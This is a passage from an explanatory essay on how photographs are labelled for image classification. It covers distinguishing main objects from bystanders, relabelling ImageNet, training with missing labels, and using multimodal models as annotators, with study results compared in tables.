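Several independent captions of each photograph could provide better evidence. Suppose that two people caption each picture, each deciding separately what to mention. With a presence of 0.95 and a relevance of 0.10, both would mention a dog with probability 0.95 × 0.10², or about 1%. With the values swapped, the probability would be 0.10 × 0.95², or about 9%, because both people would nearly always mention a dog when there was one. COCO has five captions per image, but Misra and colleagues merged them into a single yes or no for each word, which discards this information. A simpler way to find out which values are right would be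 to have people check a sample of the photographs for dogs.

The method also depends on where the labels come from. A relevance factor trained on ImageNet-1k's labels would partly learn which object somebody had searched for, and could rate a pickelhaube as more relevant than a uniform for that reason alone.

### Telling subjects from bystanders

Once an object has been located, a model can learn to predict its relevance directly from human ratings. Hasan, Crandall and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks*, did this for people, so that software could blur passers-by without blurring the subjects. They defined a subject as a person who is important to the photo's meaning, for instance because the photographer captured them intentionally, and a bystander as anyone else in the photo.

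Hasan and colleagues drew boxes around 5,000 people in photographs of one to five people from Google's Open Images collection. At least three raters judged each box. After removing boxes that held no real person, they had 2,287 subjects, 1,515 bystanders and 278 people whose average rating put them in neither group.

The raters judged whether the person was posing, aware of the camera, comfortable and willing to be in the photo. They also judged whether a similar-looking stranger could replace the person without changing the photo's purpose. Replaceability was the best single predictor of the label, explaining about 44% of the variation, compared with 22% for posing and 19% for size. That isn't surprising, because it is close to a restatement of the definition. It gives an odd result for a marcher in a crowd, since almost any marcher could be replaced even though the marchers are the subject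 of the photo.

Hasan and colleagues compared classifiers that used different information. Always answering "subject" would be right about 60% of the time. A simple classifier that used the pixels of the cropped person reached 66%, and one that used only size, distance from the centre and the number of people reached 76%. A classifier that instead used more detailed features of the body, pose and facial expression reached 78%.

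The best automatic method first used the detailed features to predict the raters' answers about posing, replaceability and the photographer's intention, then combined these predictions with the person's size to classify the person as a "subject" or "bystander". It was right 85% of the time, compared with 86% for a classifier given the raters' real answers. The intermediate ratings seem to have helped the model extract the relevant information from features it already had.

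The method was more accurate when raters agreed more, scoring 93% on photographs where all of them agreed with the final label and 80% where only 67% did. In the second group, it did better than an individual rater, who matched the final label only 67% of the time even though the rater's own vote had helped decide it. The method was also 84.3% accurate on 600 people in COCO images, so it had not just learned patterns specific to one collection.

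Niu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone's Privacy Matters!*, built a more accurate classifier that uses faces, because many photographs on social media don't show whole bodies. It measures each face's size relative to the image and to the largest face, its position, the angle of the head, and the blur and contrast. It also uses the number of faces and features of each face's appearance from a neural network. Niu and colleagues trained it on 43,948 faces. It was right 95.8% of the time on Twitter images, compared with 82.7% for their own reconstruction of the method of Hasan and colleagues, and 93.2% of the time on COCO images, compared with 75.3%.

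Most of the useful information was in the measurements. On a separate test set, the classifier was 93.0% accurate using only the measurements, 76.2% using only the appearance features, and 94.5% using both. The measurements include comparisons with the rest of the photograph, which a crop of one face can't provide. But they can also mislead the classifier, which tended to call other subjects bystanders when one subject's face was very large. Its accuracy fell from 97.2% on images with one subject to 85.4% on images with more than ten.

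The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair, because Niu and colleagues redefined a subject as someone who actively took part in the taking of the picture, which they consider a better guide to consent. Under the older definition, a singer photographed on stage by the audience is a subject even without noticing the camera. Under the newer one, the singer may be a bystander, and so may every marcher at the protest who isn't looking at the photographer. A method trained to find people who matter to the photo's meaning will therefore score lower when tested on who took part. The newer classifier is probably better at protecting privacy, but its definition of a subject is further from what the photograph is of.

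### Asking a multimodal model for the main object

A multimodal large language model may need no special training to separate presence from relevance, because a user can ask it for either everything visible or the main object. For the protest photograph, a model that follows the wording should answer "placards" when asked for the main object and include the whippet when asked for everything visible. Erasing the whippet should then shorten the list without changing the main object.

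The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues used both kinds of request, though not to compare them. In one task, the models received all 1,000 ImageNet-1k class names and chose the one that best described the main object. In another, they received no list and had to give the most specific label they could for the "dominant object", ignoring any others. Software then matched each answer to the class name closest in meaning.

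Switching tasks affected the models differently. On images with several valid labels, GPT-4o (2024) gave a valid answer 82.3% of the time with the list and 76.6% without it. Qwen3-VL did better without the list, at 78.7% compared with 73.9%. The software also matched answers that weren't on the list. These changes are weak evidence about the effect of the words "main" and "dominant", which mean nearly the same, because the list and the required level of detail changed as well. The scoring also gave full credit for naming a minor object.

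The only images for which Kisel and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list all the labels present were those whose recorded label their annotators had rejected. Its accuracy on these images was about 34%, compared with 36–37% when it had chosen one main object from the list of classes. One would expect asking for all the labels to produce a valid one more often, but this request also required numerical class codes instead of names. In a separate test on 625 images, switching from names to codes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81.9% to 78.1%, a drop large enough to account for the difference. Accuracy also means something slightly different for a list of labels than for a single answer.

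Their multiple-choice test shows that the phrase "main object" can matter little when the options are restrictive. The question was "What is the main object in this image?", and the options were the recorded label and three random classes. On images with several valid labels, including the recorded one, GPT-4o chose the recorded label 99.8% of the time. Recorded labels often name something other than the main object, so the model must sometimes have picked a minor one. That was the sensible choice, because none of the other options was in the picture. A person choosing between "whippet", "teapot", "volcano" and "accordion" would also pick "whippet" for the protest photograph.

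Other photographs in the same request can also change the answer. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL ten images at a time, either mixed at random or all with the same recorded label. The instructions stayed the same.

| Model | Order of images | Matches the recorded label | Matches any valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mixed | 75.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | Same label | 86.0% | 84.6% |
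| Qwen3-VL | Mixed | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | Same label | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Grouping the images often led the models to give every image in the batch the same label. For GPT-4o, matches with the recorded label rose by 10.2 points, but valid answers rose by only 3.8 points. So in at least 6% of the images, the model either switched from one valid object to another or adopted a recorded label that the annotators had rejected. The model would be much more likely to label the protest photograph "whippet" if it appeared among nine portraits of whippets. A person who guessed what the collection was for might well do the same.

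A proper test of the instruction's wording would change only that wording, keep the photograph, class list and answer format the same, and send one image at a time. Photographs whose dominant objects are marked would suit this test. Newer models' existing scores on such photographs don't separate the effect of the instruction from that of a preference the models would have under any wording.

### Viewers' agreement and the photographer's intention

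All these methods learn from viewers, who have to guess what the photographer meant. Spain and Perona measured how important objects were in Shore's pictures by asking 25 strangers what they saw. The result could be a very good estimate of what another stranger would say without matching what Shore had in mind.

Hasan and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed that the photographer had intended to capture the person. Of the ratings the researchers tried to predict from the images, this was the hardest, with an average error of 1.30 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.08 for posing and 0.67 for comfort. According to the researchers, this is because the rating depends on the whole scene, and their features were taken from one person at a time.

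The same rating also poorly predicted whom the raters considered a subject. It explained only about 6% of the variation in the labels, and the relationship ran in the wrong direction. The more strongly raters agreed that the photographer had meant to capture someone, the lower the odds that they labeled that person a "subject". The most likely explanation is a reversed scale or a confusing question. Even with the sign corrected, the rating would be far less informative than replaceability, although the definition of a subject that the raters saw explicitly mentioned intention.

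More raters would make such labels more consistent, but wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to the photographer's intention. If the photographer at the protest had been following the whippet and photographed it just as the crowd closed in, a hundred viewers might still agree that the photograph is of the march. A model trained on their answers would learn to label the march as the subject.

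## How photographs should be labelled

Someone has to decide how to label each photograph in a dataset, even if viewers can't know what the photographer meant. That decision affects what a model learns and which of its answers count as mistakes.

### Five records of the same protest

The table compares five labelling conventions. The last column uses the earlier example of 100 photographs that all show placards and a dog, 20 of which came from a search for dogs. It gives the output for "dog" that minimises the training loss of a classifier with independent yes/no outputs, if unrecorded objects count as absent and the classifier can't distinguish the photographs.

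| Convention | Record for the protest photograph | Best output for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a search query | "Placard" or "dog", depending on the search | 0.2 |
| One label for the main object | "Placard" | 0 |
| Every visible object | Placards, dog, jackets, shoes, perhaps somebody's watch | 1 |
| Every object noticed at first sight | Placards, and the dog if the annotator noticed it | The share of photographs in which an annotator noticed the dog |
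| Boxes with a mark for dominance | Boxes around the objects noticed at first sight, with only the placards marked | The same share, with dominance available as a separate output |

Labelling each image with the search query used to find it takes the least work, because a worker answers only one question per image. Recording yes or no for every class in ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training images would take more than a billion answers. Single labels also make results comparable. Researchers have scored models on the same labels since 2012, and *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) still describes ImageNet-1k as the standard dataset for training and evaluating vision models. In their 2024 study of the dataset's flaws, Kisel and colleagues considered removing the multi-label images, but thought there were probably too many in the validation set for the remaining images to work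 as a standard test.

Search labels also have the advantage of sometimes naming a minor object, such as a small dog in a crowd. This gives the model some evidence that the dog is there, whereas a main-object rule counts every such dog as absent.

Labelling a photograph by its main object suits anyone who wants to know what the photograph is of. It also fits the usual definition of the task, which is to assign one label to an image with one dominant object (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*). Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, argue that the object people choose as the main one carries the most visual information. As an example of a label that does not name the main object, they cite a photograph of a stage labelled "electric guitar" in ImageNet-1k.

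Volkov and colleagues doubt that a dominant-object rule would fully solve the problem. Dominance is subjective, and many photographs contain several objects of similar prominence. In a wedding portrait, annotators would have to choose between the groom and the gown, and a model that predicted the other would get no credit.

Labelling every visible object avoids that choice, but the labels then depend on how hard each annotator looks. The ReImageNet group started with this rule and dropped it for that reason. In a photograph labelled "balloon", its annotators also found a minivan and a car wheel, and in one labelled "fountain", a T-shirt and a sock. Some of these objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and relying on the context. Such labels could also train a model to guess from context. If nobody can recognise the sock by its appearance,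 the label mostly rewards the model for answering "sock" wherever there are feet.

Recording what people notice at first sight removes most of these cases, but a missing label can then mean either that the sock is absent or that nobody noticed it. If nobody noticed it, a model that correctly names it gets no credit. Annotators still differ in what they notice and what they consider dominant, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge.

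Labelled boxes with the dominant objects marked record whether an object is present separately from whether it is relevant, a distinction that the model of Misra and colleagues had to infer from captions. The boxes also show which object each label belongs to, so the same annotations can test detection and, except where one box covers a crowd, counting. Researchers can reduce these annotations to a list of labels by ignoring the boxes, or to something close to a main-object label by keeping only the dominant objects, but they cannot recover the boxes from either. The expanded crops in ReImageNet contain one annotated object each, which allows strict single-answer scoring. Giunchiglia and colleagues recommend a similar order of work, in which annotators locate objects before naming them.

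The drawback is the amount of work. ReImageNet took seven trained annotators and repeated changes to the guidelines. It covers only the validation images, and the training set is about 25 times as large.

### How new labels changed models' scores

Two studies by the Prague group scored models on the original labels and then on new ones, counting any valid label as correct. The table gives the change in percentage points.

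| Model | ReImageNet, all classes (August 2026) | 625 classes (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (MLLM) | not tested | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL (MLLM) | +6.1 | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in August, GPT-4o in March (MLLMs) | +5.1 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (VLM) | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| DINOv3 (nearest neighbours) | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| EfficientNetV2 (supervised) | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| EVA-02 (supervised) | +0.05 | −0.1 |

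The March gains are larger partly because Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct on images with no valid label, whereas the August study excluded those images. They made up 4.3% of the March images, so this rule alone would add 4.3 points to the score of a model that had matched none of the recorded labels on them.

Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent weakness of MLLMs as classifiers comes from noisy labels and flawed tests. They also report that models that depend more on supervised training gain less from corrected labels, possibly because they had already learned the old labels' mistakes.

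EVA-02's results support this, although its overall score hardly changed. The ReImageNet annotators rejected the recorded label on 4,150 images that have a different valid label. EVA-02 gives a valid label on about 1,400 of these, all of which had counted as errors. Since its score hardly changed, it must have lost about as many correct answers on other images, which could happen only where it had given a label the annotators rejected. EVA-02 therefore gives the rejected label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images, or 33%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 14% for the largest SigLIP 2 model and zero for GPT-5.4.

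The class "tiger cat" shows how a classifier can learn labelling mistakes and repeat them on new images. Kisel and colleagues found in 2024 that the class, meant for striped domestic cats, also contains many tigers in both the training and the validation images. A version of CLIP labelled 24% of the class's training images "tiger". A classifier trained on those images learns to call some tigers "tiger cat", and the old validation labels count that answer as correct. A model that learned what a tiger is from captions is marked wrong when it correctly labels one of these tigers "tiger".

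Some of the 1,370 answers can be explained in other ways. EVA-02 may confuse the same similar species that the original workers confused, and the new annotators may sometimes be wrong.

Mistakes in the old labels can't explain most of the supervised models' lead. On the 28,685 images where the old and new labels agree on a single class, EVA-02 is right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%, though some of that gap may come from converting GPT-5.4's free-text answers into class names.

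A small test with an expert's labels gives clearer evidence that better labels can change the ranking. Kisel and colleagues used 159 photographs from four classes in the weasel family, which an expert had relabelled for the 2024 study. With the new labels, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3% for GPT-4o, from 67.9% to 91.8% for the largest SigLIP 2, and from 73.6% to 80.5% for EVA-02, which fell from first to last of the three. Such reversals are probably rare, because the original labels for these classes were unusually bad and the expert confirmed only 70% of them. But the results suggest that the gains of the language-trained models are at least partly real, and that some of EVA-02's accuracy on the old labels came from predicting ImageNet's mistakes.

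### Training with missing labels

Relabelling a test set doesn't help a model trained on one label per photograph. If the protest photograph's only label is "placard" and the developer treats everything else as absent, training penalises the model for correctly detecting the dog, as it does when a caption leaves the dog out.

In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) took fully labelled collections, kept one randomly chosen positive label for each training photograph, and tested how well the resulting models found every object. On COCO, a ResNet-50 trained on complete labels reached a mean average precision of 75.8. It reached 70.5 when trained with one positive label per photograph and all the true absences, and 64.1 when every other category was assumed absent. Leaving out the other objects therefore lowered the score by about 5 points,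 and wrongly marking them absent lowered it by another 6, although only about 2 in every 79 assumed absences were wrong.

The simplest remedy they tried reduces the penalty for the assumed absences. With 80 classes, each absence gets a weight of 1/79, so that together they count as much as the one known label. In the example of the 100 protest photographs, the best output for "dog" becomes

*q* = 20 / (20 + 80/79) = 0.95

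instead of 0.2. But the same rule also inflates outputs that ought to be low. If 100 similar street scenes included just two with dogs, both labelled "dog", the best output would be 0.62 for all of them. The rule raises every output without changing their order, and mAP depends only on the order. That may be why it improved the COCO score by less than a point, to 64.8.

Another remedy, which Cole and colleagues call ROLE, fills in the missing labels during training. It stores an estimate for every class in every image. The classifier learns to match the estimates, and the estimates move towards the classifier's outputs. Both must also fit the known labels and the average number of objects per image. Without the condition on the average, a model could fit the known labels by predicting every class in every image. ROLE scored 69.0 on COCO when the researchers first trained only the final layer.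 A much simpler method, which makes every yes and no label slightly less certain, scored 69.2 after the same initial training.

On PASCAL VOC, a ROLE classifier trained on fixed image features scored 86.5 with a twentieth of the labels, against 86.7 with complete labels. It did much worse on a collection of bird photographs with more than 30 attributes each. The method also needs somewhat more labelling than the one-twentieth figure suggests, because Cole and colleagues took the average number of objects from complete labels and used fully labelled validation images to choose their settings.

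Arroyo (2023), in *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, trains two networks. The first learns from training images with one label each, then predicts complete labels for those images. The second learns from these predictions and performs nearly as well as a network trained on the real complete labels.

### Labels for parts of a photograph

Training usually involves random crops, which add another problem. A crop of the protest may contain only placards and still carry the label "dog". In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) used a strong classifier, trained on a large additional collection, to assign several labels to every region of the 1.28 million training images. Each crop then gets the labels of the regions it covers. Models trained this way did better on ImageNet, on multi-label classification and on other tasks to which they were transferred. However,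 the new labels can only be as good as the classifier. If it overlooks dogs in crowds, models trained on its labels will probably do so too.

*Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (Verelst, 2022) describes a method that needs no outside classifier. For each training image, it keeps a running average of heat maps that show where the model has found each class. If a crop cuts off the labelled object, the map still indicates what the crop contains. The method improved multi-label results on COCO, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet-1k.

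Chen and colleagues use CLIP's predictions on image crops to guide its training, without any human labels. These predictions are fairly plausible because CLIP tends to favor a single object.

### When the missing labels are always the minor ones

Cole and colleagues kept one random label for each image and warned that real annotators may prefer larger or more familiar objects. In *Seeing Beyond the Obvious*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the one label is always the most salient. They chose that label in three ways, each a stand-in for human judgement. The table shows the mAP on COCO, where complete labels gave 79.2.

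| Label kept for each training image | Ordinary yes/no training | Jin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| The class CLIP was most confident about | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| The class a classifier was most confident about | 56.3 | 69.8 |
| The class with the largest region | 46.1 | 58.4 |

Under ordinary training, results differ by almost 17 points between the first and last rules, which is more than the new method gains under any of them. Labelling the largest object is especially harmful, probably because a spoon or a handbag is rarely the largest thing in a picture. A model can make up for randomly missing labels by learning from similar photographs that have them, but there are no such photographs if small handbags never get the label. In the protest example, reducing the penalty for assumed absences doesn't help under a main-object rule, because the best output for "dog" remains 0 at any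 weight.

Jin and colleagues also found that the salient examples of a class look different from the hidden ones. Earlier methods represent "handbag" by a typical vector, or prototype, computed from photographs labelled "handbag", and hidden handbags may not resemble it much. Their method adds a second prototype:

1. After each pass through the data, the model proposes the unlabelled class it is most confident about in each image.
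2. CLIP checks whether the image matches the name of that class well enough.
3. For each class, the vectors of up to 100 surviving candidates are averaged into the second prototype.
4. If a class is among an image's three best matches by the second prototype but not by the first, its training target may rise.

Only 16.8% of the classes singled out in the last step were in the image, though random picks did far worse, at 1.5%. The method works with such unreliable guesses because it adjusts the targets by degrees instead of marking the objects as present. On the largest-region rule, it scored 3.9 points higher than the best earlier method, GPR-Loss from 2025, but still fell 21 points short of complete labels.

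These scores measure whether a model finds every object in a photograph, but main-object labels record only one. A model trained on those labels may still be very good at naming the main object. The results count against labelling only the main object if people also want the model to identify the other objects, but not otherwise.

### Multimodal models as annotators

A multimodal large language model can produce long lists of labels cheaply. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost at as little as a thousandth that of human labelling. They had Qwen3-VL label COCO and a harder collection, Objects365, and compared its labels with the human ones.

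When the smaller version of Qwen3-VL was given a list of classes and asked which were present, it found 95% of the labelled objects on COCO, but 34% of its answers were wrong. When it was asked a separate yes/no question about each class, it found 92%, and 24% of its answers were wrong. In one street scene, the list led it to report a bus that wasn't there. Xie and colleagues attribute such errors to the model writing its answers one after another, so that the objects it has already named influence the next. This is a serious fault in a labeller, because if it adds buses to streets that have none, a model trained on its labels learns that a street is good evidence for a bus.

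Xie and colleagues' own system, TagLLM, combines the two kinds of question. It first uses questions about groups of classes that often appear together, then checks each candidate with a yes/no question that clarifies ambiguous names such as "tie". This reduced the share of wrong answers to 16% while finding 89% of the objects, in about a tenth of the computing time needed for a yes/no question about every class. On COCO, a ResNet-101 trained on labels from the larger version scored only 0.5 points of mAP below one trained on human labels. On Objects365, the gap was 1.4 points. For some classes in Objects365, the model's labels gave better results than the human ones, mainly, Xie and colleagues believe, because the human annotators had made many mistakes.

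Trained annotators make mistakes too. In the March study, Kisel and colleagues had annotators re-examine the images whose original label had been rejected in the first round of annotation. Each annotator saw four proposals in random order, without their sources: the original label, the first-round labels, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the first round, annotators adopted its answer, alone or alongside others, in about half the cases. Among the disputed images with a single first-round label, that label was completely wrong 51% of the time. In many other cases, annotators kept their earlier labels and added nothing from GPT-4o. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models do better together than either does alone, and are now checking ReImageNet with suggestions from multimodal models.

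### Grading models on labels that models proposed

The second round also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the re-examined images from 34% to 55%. Much of that gain is probably deserved, since the annotators didn't know which answers were GPT-4o's. But annotators may accept a plausible suggestion they wouldn't have thought of themselves, and only the models whose answers they saw could benefit directly. Models that made no suggestions would give a fairer estimate of the improvement.

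If a model's answers became the labels without a human check, that model would score 100% by definition, and similar models would get credit for making the same mistakes. Volkov and colleagues warn that such tests may measure agreement with the labelling model instead of ability.

Human review doesn't remove the influence of the labelling procedure, which can go in either direction. Volkov and colleagues rescored current models on three older sets of labels that people had chosen from models' suggestions, and on their own labels for the same images.

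| Source of the older labels | EVA-02, older labels | EVA-02, ReImageNet labels | EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4, older labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 96.3% | 91.2% | 18 points |
| Beyer and colleagues | 91.4% | 91.4% | 14 points |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7% | 91.0% | 11 points |

The first row is consistent with suggestions from ImageNet classifiers favouring a later ImageNet classifier. The third row shows the opposite, apparently because of the human judges, who can affect the result as much as the source of the suggestions does. The workers in the study by Tsipras and colleagues settled on a single label other than the recorded one for 1,327 images. EVA-02's predictions match the workers' labels on 16% of these images but match ReImageNet's on 77%, so the workers were probably often wrong.

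Agreement between models is a risky substitute for human labels because models can make the same mistake. Volkov and colleagues estimated the labelling errors in several test sets derived from ImageNet by counting how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed with each other but not with the label. The rate was 14.8% for ImageNet-A, against 2.6% for the same classes in ImageNet-1k, and they treat the excess as a lower bound on the additional labelling errors. But ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Two models are more likely to make the same mistake on such photographs, so the true number of additional labelling errors could be below that bound.

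### Where to spend the effort

Anzaku and colleagues argue that test sets should record all valid labels even if training sets still can't be labelled completely. This seems the right priority, because a test set is small enough for people to label carefully. A wrong test label also directly affects the comparison between models, whereas training methods can compensate for some missing labels.

In test photographs, it is worth drawing a box around each object and marking whether it is dominant if anyone wants to know whether a model tells the subject from the other objects. Annotators need to make this decision for every box, so that an unmarked box means they considered the object and found it minor. Having several people judge each image independently would also show where they disagree about what is dominant. Annotators could label a random sample before seeing any model's suggestions,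 to measure how much the suggestions change their answers.

If the budget allows only one label per training photograph, which object to label depends on the model's purpose. Labelling the main object is best for a model that has to identify the subject of a photograph. Labelling a randomly chosen object is better for a model that has to find every object, because small dogs then get labelled at least sometimes. Also asking labellers whether the object is the main one would add some information about relevance and take only one more click.
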